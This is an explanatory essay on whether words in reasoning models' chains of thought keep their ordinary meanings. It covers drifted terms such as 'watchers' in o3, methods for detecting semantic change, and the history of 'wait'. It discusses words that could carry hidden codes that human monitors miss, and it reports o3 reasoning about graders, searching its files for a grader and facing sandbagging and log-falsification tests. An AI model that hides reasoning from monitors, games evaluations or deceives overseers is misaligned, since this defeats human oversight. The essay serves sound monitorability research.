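# Testing whether reasoning words keep their public meanings

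## What does it mean for a reasoning word to keep its public meaning?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before its final answer. The trace usually reads like a person working through the problem in English. Developers and safety researchers read it to learn how the model reached its answer and to look for signs of cheating or deception. They assume that the words in the trace mean what they mean in ordinary English.

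Two observations about OpenAI's models cast some doubt on that assumption. The first is that some words appear where no English speaker would put them. In some traces, "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows" pile up in passages that no longer parse. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2025) adds "marinade", which he or she says appears thousands of times as often in the traces of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, as in ordinary text. Readers of such passages can at least tell that the words are being used strangely.

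The word "watchers" looks ordinary, so a reader may not notice if its meaning has changed. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya report that over part of o3's training this word seemed increasingly to refer to whatever oversees or scores the model from outside the story of its task. Suppose the story is about a company whose managers inspect its logs, and the trace contains the sentence "the watchers may check this". A reader will think of the managers. If the word means the program that grades the test, the reader will be wrong about what influenced the model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to spot terms of this kind, whereas comparing word frequencies with ordinary web text was enough to find the odd words.

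A word can keep its dictionary meaning while its reference changes. The OpenAI claim about "watchers" concerns reference, that is, who or what the watchers are. A commenter on 1a3orn's post thought the basic sense, that someone is likely to read the trace, was perfectly adequate. That may be right about the dictionary meaning, but it doesn't settle whether the reference has changed.

### Why the wording is free to change

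A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one at a time. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as the repeated use of a single function:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

$S_k$ is the sequence of tokens so far, $M$ is the model, and $\oplus$ appends the new token. The model does a lot of computation to choose each token, but the next round starts again from the tokens alone. (Real systems store some intermediate values to save time, but they could recompute all of them from the tokens.) Levy and colleagues compare this to a person in a room with a whiteboard, whose memory vanishes every ten seconds and who can add one word to the board each time before forgetting. The person could write plain notes, but abbreviations or private signs would work just as well if the person read them the same way after each memory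 loss, even though a visitor could easily misread them.

Whether a model leaves plain notes depends on its training. Much of the training of reasoning models is outcome-based reinforcement learning: the model attempts a problem many times, a checker compares each final answer with the correct one, and the training procedure makes the successful attempts more likely. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write down what this procedure maximises. Let $x$ be a prompt, $z$ a trace and $y$ the correct answer. The model $\pi$ writes the trace $z$ with probability $\pi(z\mid x)$ and, having written it, gives the correct answer with probability $\pi(y\mid x,z)$. If a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0, the expected reward on this prompt is the probability of the correct answer summed over every trace the model could write:

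$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{z}\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)$$

Training raises the average of this quantity over many problems. The first factor is how often the model writes a given trace, and the second is how often it answers correctly afterwards. Neither factor measures how the trace reads. If we swapped two words everywhere, say "increase" and "marinade", both in the traces the model writes and in how it responds to them, each trace would keep its probability and success rate under the new spelling. The sum would contain the same terms in a different order, so the reward would not change.

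In a hypothetical case, a model writes a readable trace half the time and a garbled one the other half, and it answers correctly 90% of the time after either. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9. If it stops writing the readable trace, the reward is still 0.9. If the garbled trace led to the correct answer 92% of the time, training would favour it. Wording therefore affects reward only through the model's own ability to use what it has written, and not through a human reader's ability to use it.

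The argument shows that drift is permitted, but not that it will happen. Training starts from a model that learned its language from human text, and nothing in the formula pushes a useful word away from its ordinary meaning. Sullivan and Koller prove that this kind of reward sets no upper limit on drift, but their proof covers only which sequences of checkpoints (saved copies of the model at successive stages of training) are possible, not which are likely. The formula also applies only when the developer rewards nothing but correctness. DeepSeek, for instance, added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained its model R1, which slightly reduced performance. A reward like that would keep Chinese words out of an English trace, but it wouldn't stop "watchers" from coming to mean something other than the people in the story.

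Strange words can also get in by accident. As 1a3orn explains, when an attempt succeeds, training makes everything in it slightly more likely, including a stumble or stray repetition that happened to follow some good reasoning. Meta's researchers seem to have seen something similar in CWM, a model for writing code. According to their report, which a commenter on 1a3orn's post quotes, gibberish usually lowers the reward and declines early in training, but it can increase later, once some attempts that contain it succeed and get reinforced.

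### What a word in a trace may be doing

The public meaning of a word is what a competent reader of the language would take it to mean in that context. Reading a trace at face value assumes that its words have their public meanings and that the model uses them with those meanings. DeepSeek's researchers highlighted an "aha moment", when R1 wrote "aha" in the middle of a problem as if it had suddenly realised something. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University objected, in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), that the presence of human-looking words is little evidence that they serve the purposes humans use them for. This challenges the second assumption, since a reader can know what "aha" means without knowing what it does in the trace.

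A drifted word is one whose frequency, contexts or reference in traces has moved away from ordinary usage. Hidden load is any effect of a word on the model's later text or answer that the word's public meaning does not account for. Researchers can look for drift by reading traces and counting how words are used. Hidden load is causal, so finding it generally requires an intervention, such as changing the word and seeing whether the answer changes too.

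Suppose a model is working out how many crates a shop has left from a stock of 100, and the word "ledger" appears in its trace. The word could be there in any of five ways.

| Possibility | Invented line of reasoning | What "ledger" does in it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | "The ledger shows 40 crates sold, so 60 are left." | It refers to the shop's accounts, and the next step depends on what they contain. |
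| Shifted sense | "The ledger expects a whole number, so round 59.6 up to 60." | It has a fairly stable new meaning: the program that grades the answer. |
| Idle word | "So 60 are left, ledger ledger, and half of 60 is 30." | Nothing. Without it the model would continue in the same way. |
| Cue | "Ledger. Go back over it: 100 minus 40 is 60." | It triggers a habit of rechecking, though it does not mean "recheck". |
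| Code | "The ledger shows 40 crates sold, so 60 are left." | The choice of "ledger" over "register" records that an earlier total was even. |

The lines for ordinary use and for code are deliberately identical, because a word can carry a code inside a sentence that is also true and relevant, and reading the sentence will not reveal it. Shifted senses, cues and codes involve hidden load, while ordinary use and idle words do not.

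A reasoning word whose meaning has shifted still has a meaning, so a reader who learned the new one could follow the trace. Sullivan and Koller give a possible example from a small Llama model they trained on grade-school word problems. In a problem about dog grooming, the model's trace doesn't distinguish the cost of the grooming from the cost of the dog, which the problem never states. They interpret this as a change in what the terms refer to, but it might be a simple mistake. One trace isn't enough to tell which, because a word has a new meaning only if the model keeps using it that way.

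Cues are harder to distinguish from idle words. A cue may work by triggering a habit, and Kambhampati compares traces to the words people mumble to jog their memory, where it hardly matters what the words are. Or it may give the model room to compute, since every extra token adds a little computation whatever its content. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2024 result from New York University in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. Dots have no public meaning, so any help they gave must have come from something else. 1a3orn suggests that a run of filler may also put some distance between the model and an unproductive line of reasoning, making a fresh approach more likely. In all these cases the cues look as useless as idle words and differ only in their effects.

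Levy and colleagues illustrate a code with arithmetic. The Catalan numbers, which come up in counting problems, begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and a program can compute each from the ones before it. A second program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 instead, adding 10 whenever it writes to the list and subtracting 10 whenever it reads from it. At the end it subtracts 10 from the last entry and correctly reports 42, but anyone else reading the list would be misled. Words leave plenty of room for the same kind of code. Another commenter on 1a3orn's post lists eight adjectives that could go before "plan", among them "firm", "robust" and "sound", and points out that a free choice among eight carries three bits of information.

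This shows that codes are possible, but not that reasoning models use them. 1a3orn replied to the commenter that "robust" and "sound" already differ in meaning, so a model with something to record could use the differences that English provides. He also cited work in which models had difficulty reasoning in hidden codes even when researchers tried to teach them. That seems a good reason to expect codes to be rarer than shifted senses or cues, although it rests on general considerations about training, and a clear counterexample would outweigh it.

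A word may move from one row of the table to another during training. 1a3orn thinks a strange word could conceivably start as a useless by-product of training, persist because it happens to break up repetitive reasoning, and eventually acquire a real use. A conclusion about "ledger" at one checkpoint might therefore be wrong at the next.

### Strange looks are a poor guide

Odd vocabulary and hidden load can each occur without the other. For example, a trace might contain "illusions" ten times in a row, and the model might give the same answer if all ten were removed. The repetition would be ugly, but readers could still take the rest of the trace at face value.

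An odd phrase may still have a meaning that readers can work out from context. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives an example in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2025). The model was considering whether to reuse stored solutions without checking them, and it wrote in its trace that some might be invalid because of banned software libraries or "code illusions". That is not an ordinary expression, but METR's evaluators took it to concern solutions that might not be valid, and in context it is hard to read it any other way. As far as one excerpt can show, the phrase has drifted from ordinary usage but carries little or no hidden meaning.

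"Watchers" is the opposite case, and "Redwood" may be another. METR found that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly attributed its tests to Redwood Research, a real AI safety organisation. OpenAI's post suggests that the model may not have been mistaken about who wrote the tests, because it seemed to use the name for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. A reader who took the name at face value could therefore wrongly conclude that the model held a specific false belief.

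This limits what we can learn from a readability score. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model grade traces from 0 to 4 for legibility, meaning whether the user could follow the reasoning. The five reasoning models they tested averaged between 97% and nearly 100% of the maximum on hard problems that they had solved correctly. Low scores would have been evidence against reading the traces at face value. But traces with high scores could still contain any number of words like "watchers", because a sentence is just as easy to follow after its reference has changed.

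### Public meaning and completeness

A trace can mislead even when every word in it keeps its public meaning. For example, a model might take a multiple-choice quiz in which every earlier answer was B and pick B again because of the pattern, while its trace contains a fluent argument for B that never mentions the pattern. A reader could understand every sentence correctly and still be wrong about why the model chose B. Levy and colleagues cite several studies in which traces left out factors that had affected the answer.

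They call this the misconception of completeness and treat it as separate from the misconception of shared meaning. The Catalan numbers show the difference. In the plain list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, each number means what it appears to mean, but the list leaves out the calculations. To get 42, the program had to compute 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1, and none of that is written out. The list with 10 added to every entry leaves out just as much, and its numbers also don't mean what they appear to mean.

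Researchers often ask whether a trace is "faithful", meaning whether it reflects the process that produced the answer. A trace can be unfaithful because it leaves something out, because its words have changed meaning, or both, so a finding of unfaithfulness does not by itself show that any word has lost its public meaning. Emmons and colleagues distinguish these causes by scoring coverage separately from legibility. Coverage is whether the trace contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same answer. A trace in a language the user cannot read may still earn full marks for coverage if a translation shows that the steps are there. A trace with full coverage can still be unfaithful. In the quiz example, the argument for B could contain every step a person would need without being what led the model to B. Replacing or redefining the words in that argument one by one would not reveal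 the pattern that decided the answer, because the pattern is not in the argument.

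## Is the word used differently in different contexts or at different stages of training?

Researchers can collect the traces in which a model uses a word and work out what it refers to in each, as a dictionary-maker does with sentences. A single strange use could be a slip, but if "watchers" refers to managers in the story in most traces from early in training and to the grading program in most later ones, the word's meaning has probably drifted.

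### Labelling uses by hand

To find out whether o3's use of "watchers" changed during training, researchers could run several checkpoints on the same tasks and collect every occurrence of the word, including the singular and capitalised forms. They would keep the prompt with each occurrence, and enough of the trace to tell who the watchers are. One sentence is rarely enough, since "the watchers may check this" could refer to managers or a grading program.

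They then sample the same number of occurrences from each task at each checkpoint. Otherwise, a change in the mix of tasks can look like a change in how the model uses the word. For example, "watchers" might refer to the grader in 10% of its uses in a task about company logs and 60% of its uses in a coding task throughout training. If 90 of 100 early occurrences come from the log task and 10 from the coding task, 15 of the 100 will refer to the grader. If 10 of 100 late occurrences come from the log task and 90 from the coding task, 55 will, even though the model's use of the word hasn't changed within either task.

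The researchers then remove the checkpoint's name from each occurrence, shuffle the occurrences, and label each one as somebody in the story, something outside the story that grades or monitors the model, or unclear. They hide the name because a labeller who knew the checkpoint might settle doubtful cases in favour of the expected change. Labellers can still sometimes guess the stage from the prose, because late traces tend to be stranger. At least two people should independently label some of the same occurrences, since a trend is weak evidence if they often disagree about what "watchers" refers to.

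Last, the researchers compare each label's share across checkpoints, one task at a time. They report the word's frequency separately, because a word can become ten times as common and still refer to the same things.

### Comparing uses automatically

Hand labelling is slow, and someone has to suspect a word before checking it. Linguists who study how meanings change across centuries of books have the same problem, and they have automated much of the work. In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) computed a vector for every word in each decade. A word's vector is a list of numbers that summarises which words tend to appear near it, so words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Vectors from different decades don't share a coordinate system, so Hamilton and colleagues rotated each decade's vectors to match the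 next decade's as closely as possible. A large angle between a word's vectors in two decades then suggested that its meaning had changed. "Broadcast", for example, moved away from "scatter" and "seed" and towards "radio" and "transmit".

A single vector per decade blends all of a word's uses. That would be a problem for "watchers", which could refer to managers in one trace and to the grader in the next. Giulianelli, Del Tredici and Fernández (2020), in *Analysing Lexical Semantic Change with Contextualised Word Representations*, avoided this by computing a vector for each occurrence. They used BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the surrounding passage. They grouped each word's vectors into clusters of similar uses, using an automatic rule to set the number of clusters from two to ten, and counted each period's occurrences in each cluster. Both approaches are still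 part of the standard workflow, according to *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (2026).

One of the measures that Giulianelli and colleagues used to compare two periods is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let $P$ be the shares of a word's uses that fall into each cluster in one period, and $Q$ the shares in another. Then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=H\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)\right)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(P)+H(Q)\big)$$

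where $H(P)=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the uses spread over the clusters. The formula takes the spread of the two periods averaged together and subtracts the average spread within each. If the shares are identical, the result is 0. If the periods have no clusters in common, it is 1 bit.

For a reasoning model, the comparison is between training checkpoints instead of decades. Suppose "watchers" has two clusters, one for people in the story and one for the grader. Their shares are 90% and 10% at an early checkpoint and 30% and 70% at a late one. The average shares are 60% and 40%, which have an entropy of 0.97 bits. The early shares have an entropy of 0.47 bits and the late ones 0.88, which average 0.675. The divergence is 0.97 − 0.675, or about 0.30 bits.

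That number has to be compared with the divergence that chance alone produces, since two samples of the same word will almost never match exactly. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Inherited, Not Invented* to trace the history of "wait", comparing each checkpoint with the base model from before reinforcement learning. They also split the base model's own uses into halves and measure the divergence between them, which gives a split-half noise floor. If the early checkpoint above had 40 uses of "watchers", 36 of them about people in the story, one half might contain 19 such uses out of 20 and the other 17, a divergence of about 0.02 bits. The late checkpoint's 0.30 is far above that, but a score of 0.02 would be no evidence of change.

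A single split can be misleading by chance, so researchers should repeat it many times. They should also keep all the occurrences from one problem in the same half, because they are hardly independent observations. Kou and colleagues mention one solution by the open model OLMo-3 that contains "wait" 36 times. The floor is high when a word is rare, as it often is at early checkpoints.

Giulianelli and colleagues checked BERT's vectors against human judgement. Raters scored the similarity of 3,285 pairs of uses of 16 words, and the average agreement between raters was 0.59, where 1 is perfect. BERT's similarities correlated significantly with the raters' for 10 of the 16 words, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.45. These correlations seem high enough to pick out words for closer reading, but not to decide what a particular use of "watchers" refers to, so someone still has to read a sample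 from each cluster. The clustering rule also always returns at least two clusters, so finding two is not evidence that a word has two senses.

### Matching words to actions

Reasoning traces rarely come with an independent record of what a word refers to. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, studied a system that has one, in which two models play a strategy game as a team. An instructor picks an English command, such as one to build a spearman, and an executor turns it into moves. Both models first learned from games in which two people filled these roles, so the commands started out with roughly their ordinary meanings. The researchers then trained the pair together and rewarded them only for winning, which did not require the commands to keep those meanings.

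To test for drift, Jacob and colleagues fed sampled commands to the executor and kept the cases where the command named a unit to build and the executor built some unit. They tabulated the unit named against the unit built. If 100 commands to build a swordman produced 60 swordmen and 40 spearmen, the row for "swordman" would have 0.6 on the diagonal and 0.4 off it. The off-diagonal entries across all rows added up to 2.98, equivalent to about three unit names completely losing their ordinary meanings. The total was 1.98 for an executor trained on three versions of the game at once, with a separate instructor for each. These figures compare two kinds of training, not the executor before and after training, so some of the mismatches may be mistakes it already made when it had learned only from people.

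Some meanings shifted more than others. Jacob and colleagues suspect that "swordman" was especially likely to shift because spearmen were slightly stronger in this game. An executor that misread "swordman" as "spearman" did unexpectedly well, so training would have reinforced the mistake.

They also analysed a much simpler game, in which meanings can swap completely. The instructor sees which of two buttons is correct and sends "push red" or "push blue", and the executor pushes a button. Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor sends the command for the correct button, and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor pushes the button named. The reward depends only on whether the executor pushed the correct one. Jacob and colleagues prove that training reverses the meanings whenever

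$$\theta_I+\theta_E<1$$

at the start. With $\theta_I=0.3$ and $\theta_E=0.6$, for instance, the executor usually understands the commands, but the instructor usually sends the wrong one. The executor can earn more by doing the opposite of what the command says, and by the end of training "push red" reliably gets it to push blue. In section 1's terms, this is a case where drift is not only permitted but certain, although it takes an instructor that begins by being wrong more often than right.

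A further test paired the executor with a new instructor that had learned only from people. If the executor had come to rely on private meanings, it should do worse with this partner. Its win rate fell from 65.7% to 48.4%. But the executor that had trained on three versions of the game lost nearly as much, from 76.5% to 60.7%, even though its table showed less drift. The new instructor may simply have been a worse strategist. The table is better evidence about meaning because it records what the executor did with each word.

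### "Watchers" in o3's training

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) is the main study of this kind on a frontier reasoning model. Schoen works at Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI. They examined checkpoints from a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training. They were tracking "metagaming", their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. They used five test environments for the word comparison.

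| Environment | What happens in it |
|---|---|
| Powerseeking Survey Falsification | The model answers a private survey about upgrades for a later deployment. It must then give a copy to an AI Safety Review Board, which will deny the upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. |
| Sandbagging QA (No Goal) | The model learns that doing well on a quiz will have an undesirable consequence, such as the loss of some of its capabilities. |
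| Impossible Coding Task | The model gets an impossible software task and may falsely claim to have completed it. |
| Log Falsification | The model has strong instructions to pursue a goal. It records values beyond a required threshold and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | The model repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with another player, and it can use deception to raise its score. |

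Schoen and Nitishinskaya charted the use of four words, "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", and how often each referred to something outside the story. The distinction can be subtle. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "scoreboard" could mean the running score of the game, which is part of the story, or a record outside the story of how well the model is doing on the test. All four words were rare early in this stretch of training. Later they were more common, and a larger share of their uses referred to something outside the story.

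The model's behavior provides some support for this. Explicit reasoning about "reward" increased across the environments, and the model also began searching its files for a "grader" that it assumed was there. Like the unit that the executor builds in the strategy game, this search is evidence of what a word refers to that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the sentence. However, it is evidence about "grader" and not directly about "watchers". Longer traces don't explain the trend, since metagaming rose steadily in Log Falsification while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

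The chart combines the five environments, though the researchers say they picked them for technical reasons and have no principled reason to add them together. If more of the late uses came from environments where the model often writes about graders, the combined share would rise even if nothing had changed within any environment. The early shares are also less reliable because the words were rare then.

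The labels may be less reliable than a careful human reading. People had to review many traces by hand to notice the terms, but Schoen indicates in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that a model judged what each use referred to. Kou and colleagues found that when a model judged how often other models revised their reasoning, its labels could show the opposite trend from human labels. The "watchers" trend could still be right, but this is a reason to have people label a sample from every checkpoint before relying on the size of the change.

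### A new meaning or a new topic?

Even with perfect labels, a change in what a word refers to may come from a change in what the model writes about. Hamilton and colleagues had this problem when they used different versions of a method to list the ten English words that seemed to have changed most between the 1900s and the 1990s. "Male" was on one list because people had begun using it to discuss gender equality, although its meaning had stayed the same. "Special" and "romance" appeared because some novels in the collection had advertisements on their covers. Seven of the ten words listed by the best version had really changed meaning, compared with only one of the ten listed by the worst.

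The same could be true of "watchers", because o3 was writing about graders more often by the end of this training. Suppose the model uses "watchers" in one in five passages about any kind of overseer throughout training. Early on, 90 of every 100 of these passages concern managers in the story and 10 concern the grader, so "watchers" refers to managers 18 times and to the grader twice. Later, 30 concern managers and 70 concern the grader, so the counts are 6 and 14. The shares have gone from 90% and 10% to 30% and 70%, which gives the same divergence of 0.30 bits as the worked example, even though the model is as likely as before to call managers "watchers" when it writes about them.

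What a model writes about can also depend on small details of the task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran the quiz environment in two versions and told the model in both that it was being evaluated. In one version, a score above a threshold would block its deployment, and in the other, a score below the threshold would. The model's mentions of being evaluated rose significantly over training only in the first version, where it had a reason to do badly on purpose. The results of comparing two checkpoints on words like "test" or "evaluation" would therefore depend on which version the researchers used.

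To separate changes in meaning from changes in topic, researchers could collect passages about overseers in the story and passages about graders, then count how often each kind contains "watchers" at each checkpoint. If passages about managers contain the word as often in late traces as in early ones, its meaning has probably stayed the same. If the model now calls them managers and keeps "watchers" for the grader, the word's meaning has shifted. Schoen and Nitishinskaya's chart starts from the words and counts their referents, so it cannot distinguish a change in meaning from a change in topic.

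The four words probably differ in this respect. In machine learning, "reward" already means the score that guides training, so a reader who knows the field would understand it outside the story without learning anything new. It is much harder to guess that an "aggregator" grades the model.

The difference between a new meaning and a new topic matters less to somebody monitoring one ambiguous sentence. In the invented example, a reader who assumes that "watchers" in late-training text means the managers will be wrong 70% of the time in either case.

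### "Redwood" and "Myself"

The proper name "Redwood" presents a similar problem. Schoen and Nitishinskaya counted its uses in the same five environments and found that the model wrote it more often than "OpenAI". The uses varied but generally related to deception, evaluation or alignment. In some, the model seemed to be recalling similar tasks with names like "PharmaQualityBot" and "Mine Safety", which it may have made up.

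Counting the topics can't show whether the model is wrong about who wrote the tests or uses "Redwood" as a general term, because the real organisation works on those same topics. It would be more informative to look for traces where the model names another author for a test but still calls it a Redwood test. These should be rare if the model is wrong about the author, but might be common if it uses the name as a general term.

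The dispute over "Myself" is about whether the word refers to anything special. OpenAI's models write their reasoning in an "analysis" channel and their answer in a "final" channel. Schoen guesses that "myself" refers to a persona in the analysis channel that the model distinguishes from ChatGPT, though he calls this very speculative. One trace in the published study contains the phrase "Myself (analysis channel) is internal". In the interview, Schoen also paraphrases the model's reasoning in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it expects ChatGPT to cooperate because of its training and concludes that "myself" can defect.

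Others who have read the traces think the word is usually just a substitute for "I" or "we". They can point to the same published trace, where the model later writes "Myself as ChatGPT", as though the two were the same. Schoen's side can answer that the prompts begin by telling the model it is ChatGPT, so it may just be repeating what it was told. The Prisoner's Dilemma example is also hard to interpret, because any player has to distinguish itself from its opponent, and "myself" is an ordinary word for doing so. The unusual part of Schoen's paraphrase is that the model treats ChatGPT's training as a fact about the opponent and not about itself.

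Labelling uses of "Myself" and "I" in the same tasks could help show whether "Myself" names a separate persona. If it does, it should be contrasted with ChatGPT, or with whoever writes the final answer, much more often than "I" is. OpenAI has released few full traces of this kind, so outsiders can't yet do this count on a useful scale.

### Words without a stable dictionary

Words like "illusions", "vantage" and "disclaim" can't be labelled this way. Schoen says in The Cognitive Revolution interview that he and his colleagues first hoped to assign each word a meaning, but found that the meanings depended too heavily on context. By his rough estimate, the words make sense about a third of the time. "Illusions" can make sense when the model writes about having the illusion of passing a test. Elsewhere "disclaim illusions" appears without any context that explains it, and asking o3 what such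 phrases mean hasn't helped. Schoen also points out that the uses he understands are those closest to ordinary English. He may have missed others that have a consistent function.

His best guess is that training made these words common for reasons unrelated to their meaning, and that the model sometimes found a use for them. Their frequencies fit this fairly well. Early on, the words were about as rare as in web text from 2017, and they became much more common during capabilities training. They were even more frequent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, than on the tests for deception, so they can't mainly be a private vocabulary for oversight. The long repetitions seem to have another source, since they were much rarer before o3's safety training than in the finished model. So how the released model uses a word may be a poor guide to how the word was used earlier.

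The divergence measure can be misleading for words like these. If a word makes no sense in two-thirds of its uses at each of two checkpoints, its distribution over clusters may be the same at both. The divergence will then be zero, even though the word had already lost its public meaning by the first checkpoint. Researchers therefore need to compare later checkpoints with a sample of ordinary English, or at least with a very early checkpoint.

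Foreign words in an English reasoning trace can look just as strange but still have a clear meaning. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an Apollo Research finding from OpenAI's February 2026 system card, or safety report, for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Apollo found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times GPT-5's 0.016%. According to the system card, the foreign words were often coherent substitutes for English ones, and they were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops.

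A labeller who knows the language can check whether such a word fits its sentence. If it does, the word has its public meaning in another language, and the trace can be read at face value once translated. The frequency of non-Latin script has changed enormously here, but what the words refer to may not have changed. Still, "often" allows for cases where the foreign word does not fit, and a researcher looking for hidden load would want to read those first.

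### Effects and codes

Consistent use of a word in a new way is good evidence that its meaning has shifted, but it doesn't show that the word affects the answer. o3 might always use "watchers" for the grader and still give the same answer without the sentence that mentions it. A rise in the word's frequency doesn't show that it is useful, because training can also reinforce stray words. Testing for either requires intervening on the trace.

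A test can find no change in usage even when the usage has changed. The word may occur too rarely for a change to exceed the noise floor, or it may have shifted before the earliest checkpoint in the sample. The automatic method can also miss a change in what the word refers to if the surrounding text stays similar. If "the watchers may check this" appears in similar passages at both checkpoints, BERT will give the word similar vectors even if the watchers were managers at first and are now a grading program. Human labellers who see the whole trace are more likely to notice, if something in the trace reveals the difference.

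When a model uses a word as a code, the word's usage may look ordinary. In section 1's example, the model writes "ledger" rather than "register" to record that an earlier total was even. Both words refer to the shop's accounts in every sentence, so labellers will mark every use as ordinary, and the surrounding words will look the same at every checkpoint. Researchers could expose the code by sorting the uses by whether the earlier total was even, but they would first have to think of checking the total.

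## Does a familiar word such as "wait" still signal what readers take it to signal?

Researchers can't test "wait" by labelling who it refers to, as they can with "watchers", because it doesn't refer to anybody. When a trace contains "Wait, is that correct?", readers usually take the word as a sign that the model may have found a mistake, and researchers often do too. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes "wait" in a list of ten reflective words, which became five to seven times as common during the training of R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) calls "wait" a reliable indicator of self-reflection because it accounted for about 97% of the reflections that a keyword search found. But the search counted any text containing one of its keywords as reflection, so it couldn't show whether the model was reconsidering anything.

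The ordinary meaning of "wait" is also broader than "I have found a mistake". In *Oops, Wait* (2026), uses of the word before a jump in the probability of the model's answer tend to reopen or extend the reasoning, as in "Wait, that's interesting", while uses after the jump tend to introduce a second check. A reader who treats the word as evidence of an error is therefore inferring more than its dictionary meaning supports. Kou and colleagues traced where the word came from, then tested that inference at successive stages of one model's training.

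### Where models get the word

A model that learned "wait" from text in which writers caught their own mistakes probably learned that use too, whereas a "wait" introduced by reinforcement learning alone would have no such history. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that the base model from which R1-Zero's training started already wrote "wait" and "Aha". DeepSeek's data seemed to suggest that reinforcement learning introduced the word, since "wait" was nearly absent early in R1-Zero's training and spiked after step 8,000.

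Kou and colleagues traced the history of "wait" across 120 released or final models. They mostly counted how often each model wrote the word per 1,000 tokens while solving mathematics problems from MATH-500, and they treated the word as absent if the rate was below 0.05. In 18 cases, outcome-based reinforcement learning had started directly from a base model that lacked the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed absent in 17 of the 18. One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, wrote it four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

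The exception was a General-Reasoner model trained from Qwen3-4B. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in real self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was already in the base model's training data. They excluded released models whose published accuracy they couldn't roughly reproduce, but including them would only have changed the count to 22 of 23.

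Training data introduced the word much more reliably. Of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces from a base without "wait", 13 began using it. OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from every stage of training, so Kou and colleagues could trace when that model started using the word. The rate was 0.04 per 1,000 tokens at the end of pretraining and 4.03 after mid-training, a later stage in which the developers added reasoning traces to the data. The timing suggests that the model learned the word from those traces, but it doesn't show which examples were responsible.

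Reinforcement learning can also remove "wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct traces whose sentences began with "Wait,", and the model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word didn't appear once in about three million tokens, and the model's accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. A control with a higher length limit gave almost the same result, so the word hadn't disappeared just because training favoured shorter answers. Readers therefore can't take the absence of "wait" as evidence that a model solves problems badly or that it never checks its work, since it can check its work using other words.

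### How "wait" changed in OLMo-3

The most detailed history is for OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on mathematics. The word changed in several ways.

| Measure | Base model | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per 1,000 tokens | 4.9 | 12.4 |
| Share that begin a sentence | 89.6% | 89.4% |
| Share written as "Wait," with a comma | 88.9% | 37.5% |
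| Repetitions such as "Wait, wait", per 1,000 uses | 117.6 | 213.0 |
| Average length of a sentence that begins with "wait" | 11.8 words | 6.1 words |

The frequency of "wait" peaked at 17.0 per 1,000 tokens at step 1,900 before falling to 12.4. The comma after it disappeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 1,900, as "Wait, let me" became "Wait let me". Linguists find that common expressions shorten in a similar way, such as "going to" becoming "gonna".

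The contexts in which "wait" appears also changed. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between its uses in the base model and at the final checkpoint was 0.05, against a noise floor of 0.002, so the change is small but very unlikely to be a sampling accident. If "wait" had only two clusters of uses, a shift from a 90/10 split to a 70/30 split would produce about the same divergence.

Kou and colleagues illustrate the change with one problem that the base model, a middle checkpoint and the final checkpoint all solved. The three traces contain "wait" 10, 16 and 36 times, though the last is only about a quarter longer than the first. In the base model's trace, the word introduces questions about a result. In the final checkpoint's trace, it also introduces restatements of values that were already correct, such as "Wait, 2 is 2/1." From these examples alone, a reader might conclude that the word had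 become a verbal tic.

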